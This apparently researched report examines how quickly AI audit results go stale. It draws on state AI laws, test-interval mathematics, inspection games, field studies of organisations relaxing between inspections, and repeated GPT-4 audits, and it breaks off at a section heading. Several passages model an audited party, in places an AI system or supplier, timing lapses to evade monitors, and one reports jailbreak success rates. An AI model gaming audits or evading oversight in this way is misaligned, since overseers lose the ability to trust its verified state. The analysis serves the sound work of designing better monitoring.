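Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers of *frontier* models, the most capable general AI models. Developers with revenue above $500 million in the preceding year must hire an independent auditor annually. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the California and New York laws have no parallel requirement. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later.

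The auditor examines the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the Act, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A good result would show that the company followed its published safety procedures over the year, but would not certify that any particular model is safe. It could hardly cover a model the company released the following month.

Under the Act, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report summarises the developer's own assessment of catastrophic risks and describes how far outside evaluators took part, though the developer can apparently state that they did not. If the developer materially changes its safety framework, it must publish the change and the reasons for it within 30 days. According to Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, it must also report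 critical safety incidents within 72 hours of learning of them.

An outside auditor checks the company once a year, but the company decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is small compared with the revenue at which the audit rule applies to a developer. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) reports that there is no standard for a rigorous audit of a frontier developer.

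### Expiry by date or expiry by event

Fixed dates are much easier to enforce because nobody has to argue about whether a change was substantial. A New York employer must publish the date of its latest bias audit, so an official or a rejected applicant can see whether it is more than a year old without knowing anything about the software. A fixed date also requires a new audit when nobody has reported a change, for example because an update altered a setting unnoticed or because the tool began screening a different kind of applicant.

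Even when compliance is easy to check, someone still has to check it. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, reports that the New York State Comptroller reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations that DCWP had missed, while DCWP had found only one. This is a second-hand account of the Comptroller's audit, but such a large gap suggests the city was hardly enforcing even its simple rule.

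The bigger weakness of an expiry date is that it isn't tied to changes in the system. A firm that runs an unchanged model on its own servers has to pay for a new audit every year, while a firm whose supplier replaced the model last week doesn't need one until the anniversary. The second firm also has a reason to wait, because it would have to publish the result if it were unfavourable.

Facchini therefore argues that regulators should tie new audits to changes in the model. Audits would then take place when the old result is most likely to be wrong. This works only if someone knows about the change, so Facchini would require providers to announce such changes and would not accept notice periods set out in documents that providers can edit. Otherwise, deployers of hosted models would have to respond to changes they cannot see.

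Event rules also leave the company to decide whether a change is substantial, and the company bears the cost of deciding that it is. Even an honest company may miss a decline that builds up over several small updates. Suppose a filter blocks 99 per cent of dangerous prescriptions, and each of ten updates lowers that by one percentage point. No update looks substantial compared with the previous version, but the filter now lets through 11 per cent of dangerous prescriptions instead of 1 per cent. Comparing every version with the one the auditor tested would reveal the decline. CERRE suggests that regulators could also periodically reassess whether a series of minor updates has added up to a substantial modification.

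CERRE nevertheless wants routine updates to stay outside the rule, because companies might otherwise put off improvements to avoid a new assessment. Its corporate supporters would benefit from that position, but the concern is fair, because a hospital should not have to wait three months for an assessor before fixing a known fault in a dose filter. Advance approval like the FDA's addresses much of this concern, at least for repairs that a supplier can foresee.

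The best rule for AI would require a new test of whatever a known change could affect, plus scheduled tests to catch changes that nobody noticed or admitted. Nuclear regulators combine these two approaches when they require scheduled tests and also act on contrary information. The scheduled tests should come sooner when a supplier can alter the system without telling its customers. ETSI TS 104 008, a European specification for continuous auditing, is one attempt to shorten the time between tests.

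| Rule | How long a result counts | What ends it sooner | Who must notice | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | One year from the audit | No change listed in the city's guidance | The employer tracks the date; nobody has to track changes | Enforced since July 2023 |
| EU AI Act | Up to four or five years with a notified body's certificate; otherwise no fixed limit | A substantial modification that the first assessment did not cover | Whoever makes the change; providers and deployers also monitor | High-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
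| FDA change control plans | No fixed limit | A significant change outside the authorised plan | The manufacturer | Authorised by Congress in December 2022 |
| UN Regulation 156 | Three years at most for the update system; no fixed limit for the vehicle type | An update that affects approved characteristics | The manufacturer; inspectors can read the identifier | In force since 2021 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audit repeated every year | No early audit; a new or substantially modified model requires a report | The developer | In force from January 2027; audits from January 2028 |

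## What probability theory says about the time between checks

If engineers know how often a system fails, they can calculate how much of the time it will have an undetected fault. They developed the method for equipment such as emergency pumps and shutdown valves, which stand idle until needed and so can fail unnoticed. The same calculation applies to an AI safety filter that has stopped blocking without anyone being told.

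### From a failure rate to an unavailability

Suppose that a protective system works at the moment of a check and afterwards fails at random at a constant rate λ (lambda). It stays failed until the next check, a time τ (tau) later, when somebody finds the fault and repairs it at once. A constant rate means that a working system is as likely to fail tomorrow as on any other day, however long it has been running. The probability that it has failed by a time t after the check is then 1 − e^(−λt), which starts at zero and climbs towards one. The average of this probability over the whole interval is the *unavailability* U, the share of time in which the system would not work if called on:

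U = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ (1 − e^(−λt)) dt = 1 − (1 − e^(−λτ))/(λτ)

When λτ is small, U is close to λτ/2, because the chance of a failure during the interval is about λτ and a failure at a random moment goes unnoticed for half the interval on average.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, requires engineers to estimate this quantity for protective functions needed no more than once a year. The standard's term for it is the average probability of a dangerous failure on demand, and engineers call the scheduled checks *proof tests*. Brissaud and Oliveira (2015), in *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand*, calculated this probability for several systems by four methods, from approximate equations to computer simulation, and got very similar results. The result therefore depends much more on the failure rates engineers put in than on the method.

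For example, a shutdown valve might fail unseen at a rate of two in a million per hour and be tested once a year (every 8,760 hours). Then λτ is 0.0175 and U is about 0.9 per cent. In roughly 98 years out of 100 the valve works all year, and in the other two it is useless for about half the year on average. Even on the day before the next test, the old result has a 98 per cent chance of still being right.

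Suppose, purely for illustration, that a change such as an update, a moved threshold or an edited prompt weakens the hospital's dose filter, unnoticed, every 200 days on average. With a yearly audit, λτ is 1.825 and U is about 54 per cent, so the filter is weakened more than half the time. Just before the next audit, there is a 16 per cent chance that the filter is still as the auditor found it. The shortcut λτ/2 would give 91 per cent for U, so it is too inaccurate to use for systems that change this fast. A weekly check that always detected the weakening would reduce U to about 1.7 per cent.

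Because the AI rate is assumed, it is worth seeing how the result changes with it.

| Average time to an unseen fault | Yearly check | Check every 30 days | Weekly check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 days | 86% | 25% | 6.7% |
| 200 days | 54% | 7.1% | 1.7% |
| 1,000 days | 16% | 1.5% | 0.35% |
| 57 years (the valve) | 0.9% | 0.07% | 0.02% |

A yearly audit seems too infrequent for the filter even if the assumed rate is five times too high. To keep U below 1 per cent, staff would have to test the valve about every 14 months and the filter about every four days.

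### What testing itself adds

Tests can do damage, so more checks are not always better, as they were in the cases so far. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, staff may introduce a defect that causes a failure later, reconnect the equipment wrongly, or test the wrong component.

Suppose that each test leaves the system disabled with probability p until the next test. The system is then disabled throughout a fraction p of all intervals, and U rises by about p however often staff test. If they leave the valve shut off after one test in a hundred, yearly testing gives an unavailability of about 1.9 per cent instead of 0.9, and monthly testing gives about 1.1 per cent instead of 0.07. More frequent testing cannot bring the figure below 1 per cent, so the plant would do better to have a second person confirm after each test that the valve is back in service. Accident investigators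 have found equipment left disabled in this way.

The mistake is worse if the next test does not reveal it. Suppose the hospital switches its dose filter into a test mode every night, the filter fails to switch back fully one night in a thousand, and only the yearly audit would notice. The filter would then be impaired about 16 per cent of the time from this cause alone. With weekly tests and the same flaw, the figure would be less than 3 per cent, so testing more often does harm in this case.

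A test may also take the system out of service while it lasts. If each test takes a time d, which is short compared with the interval, then U is about λτ/2 + d/τ. Lengthening the interval raises the first term and lowers the second, and the total is smallest at

τ = √(2d/λ)

Lofgren, Varcolik and Vesely (1981) calculated the best test intervals for a wide range of standby equipment in *Optimum Test Intervals for Online Testing*, a report for the NRC. For a component that fails three times in a million hours and is out of service for four hours per test, the best interval is 1,633 hours, a little over two months. The component is then unavailable about 0.5 per cent of the time, against nearly 1.4 per cent with a yearly test. Failures caused by testing do not change the best interval as long as their probability is the same for every interval, because they then add the same amount of unavailability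 whichever interval is chosen.

The interval also need not be exact. In one of the report's cases, the best interval is 447 hours, but any interval from 287 to 697 hours keeps the unavailability within 10 per cent of the minimum. That helps when engineers know the failure rate only roughly. If the true rate in the 1,633-hour case could be from one to ten failures per million hours, the best interval lies between 894 and 2,828 hours. Lofgren and colleagues concluded that staff should test about every month or two, and certainly not once a year.

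An override reduces the outage time that counts in the calculation. If staff can return the component to service during a test, and fail to do so only one time in ten, the four hours count as 24 minutes and the best interval falls to about three weeks. For AI filters, the outage can be much shorter. If a test took the hospital's filter offline for one minute, and the filter weakened once in 200 days as assumed, the best interval would be about 13 hours. If staff can test the filter while it continues to work, the formula sets no minimum interval, and the only reasons to wait are the cost of the tests and the false alarms they raise.

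### Fixed dates and random dates

An inspector who averages twelve visits a year could space them evenly or draw lots each morning, with a 12-in-365 chance of a visit on any day. For accidental faults, even spacing is better. A fault that appears at a random moment goes undetected for an average of about 15 days with evenly spaced visits, which is half an interval, and about 30 days with random visits, which is a whole average interval. Random visits leave some long gaps and some short ones, and a fault is more likely to fall into a long gap because long gaps cover more of the year. If the hospital's filter were checked weekly on average, random timing would double its unavailability from 1.7 to about 3.4 per cent.

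The result reverses when someone who knows the schedule lets the system lapse on purpose. Twelve evenly spaced visits are a little over 30 days apart. A company that switches off a costly safeguard after each visit and restores it 30 days later, just before the next, is never caught. Under the lottery, the chance that at least one visit falls within a given 30-day lapse is 1 − (353/365)^30, or about 63 per cent. Random visits are also weak against short lapses, with only a 21 per cent chance of finding one that lasts a week.

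The hospital technician who restored read-only access on 30 December would have passed every January audit. If the auditor instead made that one yearly visit on a random day, the chance of finding the write access would be 304 in 365, or 83 per cent. But after the visit, the technician would know that no other was coming that year. Deciding by lottery each day whether to visit avoids this, because the technician cannot use one visit to predict the next.

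### Inspection games

In an *inspection game*, an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may gain by breaking the rules and wants to avoid being caught. According to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), the subject grew out of the analysis of arms control in the 1960s and has since spread to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. Mathematicians usually look for an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own.

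Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives the simple example of ticket checks on public transport in Munich. A passenger who cares only about money will pay if the fare is less than the expected fine. The equilibrium share of passengers checked is therefore the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, that is one passenger in twenty. Some passengers still dodge the fare, because if everybody paid, the company would stop checking. In equilibrium the fines should exactly cover the cost of the checks. In Munich they covered only about half, even though the city's checking rate was near the calculated one. Avenhaus suggests that the checks were not really random, since regular dodgers recognised the inspectors and got away in time. An auditor whose supposedly random visits are easy to predict would have the same problem.

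Arms control inspections aim to deter all violations, regardless of how much money fines raise. If a violator gains G when undetected and loses L when caught, and there are no false alarms, deterrence requires a detection probability above G/(G + L). The lottery's 63 per cent detection probability is therefore enough to deter a 30-day lapse only if the company would gain less than about 1.7 times what it would lose if caught. A regulator who can impose only small penalties needs a much higher detection rate.

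Larger penalties do not always reduce violations. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) models an AI system and its auditor as players in a game where a larger penalty lowers the equilibrium rate of audits but leaves the rate of violations unchanged, a result known as the "paradox of penalties". Fewer audits are enough to deter violations when the penalty is harsher, so an auditor who wants to save money audits less until violations are as common as before. The auditor can escape the paradox by announcing a binding inspection rate. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses a sequential game in which, under such a commitment, a person who can count the inspections obeys the rules as long as any remain. Nothing deters him after the last one, which is another reason not to let the inspection budget run out visibly.

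It also matters whether the violator can see an inspection taking place. Avenhaus considers a site that has a thorough inspection at the end of each year and one extra visit during the year. The example assumes that both inspections find any existing violation and that there are no false alarms. If the violator can see the extra visit, the inspector's best choice is a fixed date in the middle of the year. A violation then goes undetected for half a year, whether the violator starts on 1 January or waits until the visit is over. If the violator cannot see the visit, the inspector should choose a random date in roughly the first 63 per cent of the year, with later dates more likely. The expected time to detection is then at most 1/e of a year, about 134 days.

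Visits by human auditors are hard to hide, but a supplier's customer can send test questions that look like ordinary use, and an automatic reader can copy an AI system's settings without interrupting anyone. An administrator who can read the access logs may still notice. If the checks are invisible, the hospital can get most of the benefit of both methods by checking on one random day in each month. An accidental fault would go unnoticed for about 18 days on average, close to the 15 days under even spacing. The chance of catching a planned 30-day lapse would be at least about 75 per cent, better than under the lottery. If the technician can see the checks, however, he can wait until one falls on the first day of a month and then have almost a month free.

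Researchers are only beginning to apply these models to AI audits. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) simulates an audited firm that decides when and how far to let its system drift over a series of reporting cycles, while the auditor commits in advance to a policy on timing.

### Short-notice random inspections of nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses random timing to verify that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Under its standard agreements, it normally gives at least 24 hours' notice of routine inspections where there is plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5 per cent, and at least a week's notice elsewhere. The agreements also allow it to make some routine inspections without notice, "in accordance with the principle of random sampling".

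At plants that make reactor fuel, the agency uses *short-notice random inspections*, which take place on random dates with less warning than usual. The operator records its operations in near real time in a mailbox declaration, and inspectors compare what they find with what the operator has already declared. Because the operator must commit to its declarations before it knows which days the agency will pick, a sample of visits can provide assurance about all transfers of material, including those no inspector saw. The method also counters *borrowing*, in which two plants move the same material back and forth so that inspectors count it twice. The record for *Some remarks relating to Short Notice Random Inspection (SNRI)* lists reports from 1994 and 1995 of field tests at a fuel plant.

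A hospital could have its AI system send a daily record of its live settings to an outside party, and staff could not alter the record afterwards. An auditor would compare the record with the running system on random days, so a false entry would risk detection. With an annual certificate, nobody has to state what the settings were on a given day between audits.

In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) point out that a model may schedule a visit for 2.17 on a Sunday morning, when nobody will let the inspectors in. They also admit that serious applications of game theory are still rare, and that nuclear safeguards are by far the most developed.

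### Where the assumptions fail

The formula for U assumes a constant failure rate, but AI services change when somebody releases an update or edits a setting. If a supplier releases a new version every Tuesday, a weekly check on Wednesday finds a faulty release after one day, while a check on Monday finds it after six. The formula gives an average of three and a half days for both. A hospital that knows the release dates should therefore check straight after each one.

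More fundamentally, the method is based on the assumption that a shorter interval means less unavailability. *Risk Based Test Interval and Maintenance Optimisation*, a Swedish study, found the results of such calculations fairly stable, but called for examining uncertain failure data closely because everything depends on that assumption. The assumption is wrong for any fault the original audit missed if later checks only repeat the same test.

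Calculations for backup systems usually also require failures to be independent. Suppose the plant fits a second valve like the first, and either can do the job alone. If the two fail independently and staff test them together each year, both are out of action about 0.01 per cent of the time. But Brissaud and Oliveira assume in their examples that 5 or 10 per cent of the faults found only by testing affect every channel at once. Even at 5 per cent, these shared faults add about 0.04 per cent to the time both valves are out of action, four times as much as independent faults. Similarly, the hospital gains little from a second dose filter if both filters read the patient's weight from a record that the assistant can overwrite.

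The need for protection may depend on the fault. A stuck relief valve does not cause the pressure in a vessel to rise, but people who discover that an AI filter has stopped blocking may come back and tell others. A filter that is down 2 per cent of the time could then let through far more than 2 per cent of the dangerous requests.

The most damaging assumption is that a check always detects the fault. Much depends on whether the misses are random or systematic. If each weekly check of the hospital's filter has a one-in-ten chance of missing a weakening, at random, the next check will probably catch it, and U rises only from 1.7 to about 2.1 per cent. If instead one in ten weakenings is of a kind that the weekly check always misses and only the yearly audit detects, U rises to about 10 per cent, almost all of it from those weakenings.

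Process engineers have long allowed for faults that periodic tests can't find. *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (2010) splits the failure rate in two, so that the time a fault could have gone unnoticed is counted from the last test only for faults the test can find. Brissaud and Oliveira make the same division. In their mildest example, a single channel has a proof test every six months that finds 90 per cent of the faults its automatic diagnostics miss, and the rest stay hidden for the full eight years of the calculation. Putting their figures into the formula gives an unavailability of about 0.27 per cent from the faults the test can find and 0.47 per cent from those it can't, so testing twice as often would reduce only the 0.27 per cent.

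The same mistake can make a series of audits look stronger than it is. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an auditor inspects 8 of an organisation's 20 controls each year and recognises a deficiency in an inspected control 80 per cent of the time. One audit has a 32 per cent chance of catching a given deficient control, and three yearly audits have a 69 per cent chance. The three-year figure holds only if the auditor draws a fresh sample each year and misses deficiencies at random. If the auditor inspects the same eight controls every year, it falls to about 40 per cent. If the auditor also misses the same deficiencies every year, it stays at 32 per cent.

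*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that the audit cycle matters less than the detection rate within it. In this example, whether that holds depends on how the detection rate is improved. An auditor who never missed a deficiency in the eight inspected controls would raise the three-year figure to 78 per cent, while auditing twice a year with the old error rate would raise it to 90 per cent. Automatic checks that covered all 20 controls and still recognised 80 per cent of deficiencies would raise it to over 99 per cent.

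Checks can also raise false alarms. At the hospital, a nightly check with a 1 per cent false alarm rate would raise between three and four a year, compared with about two real weakenings at the assumed rate. Staff who find that most alarms are false may stop investigating them and so miss the real weakenings. Tools that look for changes in AI services also both miss real changes and raise false alarms.

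When nobody knows the failure rate, an organisation can choose the interval between checks based on how much harm a fault could do before somebody finds it. The IAEA does something similar. Avenhaus and Krieger explain that its critical times reflect the time needed to turn each material into the metal parts of a weapon, from seven days for metallic plutonium to a year for low-enriched uranium. The hospital could ask how many wrong doses might reach patients during a week with a weakened filter. If that number is unacceptable, weekly checks are too infrequent, whatever the failure rate.

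## Field studies of how inspected organisations behave between inspections

To learn whether an organisation keeps to its approved state between inspections, researchers need a record of what it did when no inspector was there. Such records are rare because the inspection is often the only measurement anyone makes. A few researchers have used other data instead, including satellite readings of the air around pollution monitors, insurance records of hospital patients and nursing home payrolls.

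### Air pollution on unmonitored days

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits particle pollution in outdoor air and uses readings from monitoring stations to judge whether each county complies. Many stations run only one day in six, because staff have to collect filters by hand and send them to a laboratory. The EPA estimated in 1993 that a station costs about $21,000 a year on this schedule and $41,000 if it runs daily. It publishes the calendar of monitoring days before each year begins, so anyone can find out when the stations will be off.

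Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used data from a NASA satellite to compare air pollution on monitored and unmonitored days. The satellite passes over each area at about 10.30 every morning and estimates particle levels from their effect on sunlight. The data cover 1,193 sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. Pollution was on average 1.6 per cent higher on unmonitored days. It stayed level across the five unmonitored days and dropped sharply on the sixth, when the station was running.

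The design is strong because hardly anything else follows a six-day cycle. A monitoring day falls on each day of the week once every 42 days, so quiet weekends can't explain the drop in pollution on monitoring days. Zou also followed 490 sites where monitoring on this schedule ended. Pollution at these sites had been about 2.1 per cent lower on monitoring days than on other days, and the gap closed after the monitoring ended. Pollution rose on the former monitoring days and changed little on the others, which suggests that people had been cutting pollution on monitoring days rather than moving it to other days.

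The gap varied with a county's recent pollution. It was more than 7 per cent when the county's fine-particle level in the previous month had exceeded the annual limit, but there was no detectable gap when the level had been far below the limit. The readings were therefore least representative in the counties closest to a penalty, where regulators most needed them to be accurate.

Zou found no gap around stations that ran every day, or around more than 800 stations that mostly followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. Around stations that ran every third day, the gap was under 0.3 per cent and not statistically significant. This suggests that monitoring every third day instead of every sixth may remove much of the problem, although Zou did detect a response around third-day stations that were far from a daily station.

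It is less clear who was responsible. The EPA penalises counties, not individual factories, and local governments can ask residents to drive less and save energy when they expect bad air. Among 6,232 such warnings, Zou found that officials were about 10 per cent more likely to issue one on a monitoring day. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-product factories, which run at roughly 60 per cent of capacity, so they have room to shift production. But Zou did not observe any factory cutting its output, so this evidence is much weaker than the evidence that air quality changed with the monitoring schedule.

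The satellite is also an imperfect substitute for a station because it measures the whole column of air above a square ten kilometres wide at one moment in the morning, while a station samples air near the ground for 24 hours. If ground-level particles followed the same pattern, a station running one day in six would understate the true annual average by about 1.3 per cent. That error could change the result for a county at the limit, though it would be trivial where the air is clean.

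Local governments may also be able to avoid recording high pollution by shutting down their monitors when they expect it. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors tended to shut down when the county had issued a pollution alert based on its own forecasts. They examined more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters with this pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. Some shutdowns may be innocent, for instance if the same weather traps pollution and disrupts equipment. Still, an auditor should not assume that conditions on unrecorded days were similar to those on recorded days.

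### Deaths in hospitals during unannounced inspections

The Joint Commission accredits American hospitals after unannounced inspections. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals*, studied patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, at 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. They compared patients admitted during an inspection week with those admitted in the three weeks before and after.

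Of the 244,787 patients admitted in inspection weeks, 7.03 per cent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent of the about 1.46 million patients admitted in the surrounding weeks. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or roughly one death for every 830 admissions. In major teaching hospitals, the gap was 0.38 points.

Hospitals did not choose the inspection dates, and the two groups of patients were similar, so the comparison is fairly free of confounding. However, the effect is small and the estimate is imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for all hospitals runs from 0.01 to 0.22 points, so the true effect could be close to zero. Barnett and colleagues also shuffled the inspection dates at random 1,000 times, and the actual fall in mortality was larger than 99.5 per cent of the changes this produced.

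It is also unclear what staff did differently. Barnett and colleagues found no significant change in infections with *Clostridium difficile*, in deaths after cardiac arrest in hospital or in two standard measures of patient safety. The Rheumatologist reported a suggestion that checking prescriptions before patients go home might prevent medication errors. That is plausible, but if better care saved these patients, the other measures should also have shown some improvement. Chance is therefore a more likely explanation than the shuffling test alone suggests.

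If the effect is real, inspectors do not see an ordinary week even when the inspection is a surprise. The hospital cannot prepare in advance, but staff know about the inspection as soon as it starts. The comparison may understate the effect, because some hospitals may have expected a visit soon and been more careful in the weeks before it.

### Staffing in nursing homes

American nursing homes are inspected about once a year, and for years the public figures on their staffing came from the homes' own reports for a short period around the inspection. According to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019), researchers who used payroll records for the whole year found lower staffing than the homes had reported. One of the researchers, Grabowski, gave two likely reasons: payroll records are more reliable than self-reports, and staffing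 had been abnormally high around inspections. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference each reason explains.

Later studies followed payroll records through the inspection itself. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, found that nursing homes responded strongly to an inspection, but that nearly all the responses ended as soon as it was over. According to a summary by the Center for Medicare Advocacy (2025), a campaigning group, nurses and other staff worked more hours, and homes admitted fewer people, temporarily discharged more residents and slightly reduced their use of antipsychotic drugs. Having fewer residents raises the ratio of staff to residents even if staff hours stay the same.

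In *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2025) studied the long periods between nursing home inspections. Inspectors do not announce the date, but they rarely return soon after an inspection, so a home can relax at first and increase its efforts as the next visit becomes more likely. Mortality was highest when the risk of inspection was lowest, according to *How Inspections Shape Life and Death in US Nursing Homes*, a summary of the study from the Harris School of Public Policy.

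Two things could distort such a comparison. Inspectors may return sooner to homes they are worried about, which would make the time since the last visit partly a measure of quality. Homes that admit fewer people as an inspection approaches may also have a different mix of residents, which would affect the death rate even if care stayed the same. The fall in staffing is easier to interpret because staffing measures effort directly.

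In theory, random timing should make inspections more effective. The nursing home study *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* estimates that making the timing unpredictable would produce as much extra effort as inspecting 10 per cent more often. This would be a useful gain without extra visits, but the estimate comes from a model fitted to past behaviour, not from a trial in which homes received random inspections.

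The inspections still had some value. Chen and Dillender found that admission to a higher-rated home reduced a person's risk of death. If every home improves its behaviour for the inspector, the ratings will overstate the quality of all of them but can still rank them in roughly the right order. Similarly, a hospital could use audits to choose between two AI suppliers while doubting that either performs as well every day as it did in the audit.

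### Payment-card security before the annual assessment

Organisations that handle payment cards are assessed annually against the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), but must keep every applicable control in place all year. Some also have an interim check several months before the final assessment. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report*, the latest edition, collects the results of these checks. Nearly all the organisations checked had passed an earlier assessment.

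| Year | Organisations with every control in place at the interim check | Average share of controls missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

The average organisation was missing a smaller share of its controls in 2023 than in 2015, even though the share of organisations with every control in place fell to 14.3 per cent. Both can happen because a single missing control is enough to fail the whole standard. The version in force in 2023 had 79 main controls. If each were missing in 4.5 per cent of organisations, independently of the others, fewer than 3 per cent of organisations would have all of them in place. The actual share was higher, probably because the same organisations tend to be missing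 several controls.

Assessors most often found failures in work that staff have to keep repeating. In 2023, 38.5 per cent of organisations failed the check on whether they had run their quarterly vulnerability scans, which look for known weaknesses, and 24.6 per cent failed the check on installing security patches. By contrast, only 2.3 per cent of the controls on physical access to card data were missing. Without a proper inventory of the systems the standard covers, nobody can compare the whole live configuration with a baseline, and 27.7 per cent of organisations lacked one.

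These figures are closer to the question of a verified state than pollution or mortality, because assessors examined the controls themselves, but they are weaker evidence in other ways. The interim results are not matched with each organisation's last annual assessment, so some of the missing controls may never have been in place, and an earlier assessor may have overlooked their absence. Assessors also cannot tell from one interim check whether controls lapsed soon after the last assessment or only a week before the check.

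The figures are little help in estimating how quickly controls lapse. Suppose, for a rough calculation, that every organisation had all its controls in place at its last assessment, the interim check came eight months later, lapses occurred at a constant rate and nobody repaired them in the meantime. The average time before the first control lapsed would then be about four months based on the 2023 figure and more than 13 months based on the 2016 figure. That range is too wide for an auditor to choose an audit interval with much confidence.

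The sample is also small. The percentages are consistent with about 63 organisations in 2023 and 34 in 2022, so the 14.3 per cent would be nine organisations. Verizon attributes part of the 2023 decline to the work of moving to a new version of the standard, and considers some of the 2021 results too unreliable to use because it had so little data.

Verizon also sells assessments and consulting on this standard, so it benefits if customers believe that compliance is hard to maintain. The data came from Verizon and five other firms that assess compliance, and Verizon does not claim that the data represent all organisations. The PCI Security Standards Council, which writes the standard, cannot help check the data because it has no visibility into the survey results, according to its *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report*. The exact percentages therefore deserve little trust.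 The finding that many organisations fall short of the full standard between annual assessments is more credible, because it recurs in every year of the series.

### How far the findings apply to AI

None of these studies examined an AI system, and their results cannot provide the failure rate used in the unavailability formula. A county whose air is 1.6 per cent dirtier on unmonitored days was not necessarily out of compliance for 1.6 per cent of the time. Even the payment-card figures do not show how long any control was missing.

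The reasons for these lapses may apply to AI systems better than the size of the lapses does. Nursing homes save on wages when they relax, and factories can avoid the cost of cutting emissions. An AI supplier could likewise save money by giving each answer less computing time once an audit is over. But the hospital's dose filter needs no daily effort to stay switched on, so it might keep working long after the auditor leaves. The work around it is more likely to lapse, as pharmacists may stop reviewing the prescriptions it blocks, or nobody may add new drugs to its tests. The payment-card results similarly show more lapses in scanning and patching than in physical security.

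Researchers could study this directly with a record that continued regardless of the audit timetable, as the satellite and payroll records did. For the hospital, that could be a log of every prescription the filter examined, the settings in force and every pharmacist's review. Comparing the weeks around an audit with the rest of the year would show whether safeguards weakened after the auditor left. The log would have to be tamper-proof, or it could have the same convenient gaps as the pollution monitors' records.

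## Repeated audits of the same AI models

Researchers can repeat an AI audit exactly, unlike a nursing home inspection, by sending the model the same questions a year later and comparing the answers. Repeated audits are therefore the most direct evidence of how long a verified state lasts in AI, but few researchers have carried them out.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In the best-known early comparison, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same tasks to the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One task was a set of 100 sensitive questions that a model should decline to answer directly. GPT-4 answered 21 per cent of them in March and 5 per cent in June, while GPT-3.5's rate rose from 2 to 8 per cent. Chen and colleagues also put the questions inside a *jailbreak*, a text written to make a model ignore its safety rules.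 GPT-4 then answered 78 per cent in March and 31 per cent in June, while GPT-3.5 answered nearly all of them both times.

A model's answers vary a little even when the model hasn't changed, so the researchers also measured that variation. On an opinion survey, GPT-3.5 answered 27 per cent of the questions differently in June than in March. When they ran the same version twice, the answers differed on 2.8 per cent of the questions for the March version and 7 per cent for the June version, so chance alone can't explain the shift.

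GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 per cent, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent. These results made headlines, and many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to the first version of the paper, objected that Chen and colleagues had measured behaviour (what a model does with a given prompt) and not ability (what it can do).

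That first version had tested only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100 per cent. The reply added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", with neither really checking the numbers. Chen and colleagues later made half of their own test composite, and the fall from 84 to 51 per cent comes from this balanced test.

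The revised test may not refute the objection, because its composite numbers were easier than the reply's. The reply excluded numbers with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about 95% of composite numbers have such a factor. A model that detected small factors and otherwise answered "prime" would fail the reply's test but do well on the revised one. The March version may have done this. Both teams agree that the June version answered "composite" for almost every number.

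The drop in programming was mostly due to formatting. The June version put extra marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. After the researchers removed them, 70 per cent of its programs passed, compared with 52 per cent in March. GPT-4 had become better at programming, yet software that relied on its output would have broken more often. James Zou, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*).

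An audit certifies behaviour, so an auditor does not need to settle that question. If the hospital's assistant started writing "five milligrams" instead of "5 mg", the dose filter might no longer detect its doses, even though the assistant's medical knowledge would be intact.

A more important limit is that Chen and colleagues compared two dated versions that OpenAI offered side by side. Their study shows what happens to customers who move from one version to the next, but it does not show that a fixed version changes. Customers had to move at the time because OpenAI kept old versions for only a few months. Chen and colleagues also report contrary evidence from an earlier project, ChatLog, which monitored ChatGPT automatically and found mostly shifts of less than 5 per cent on common tests.

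### One fairness audit, a year apart

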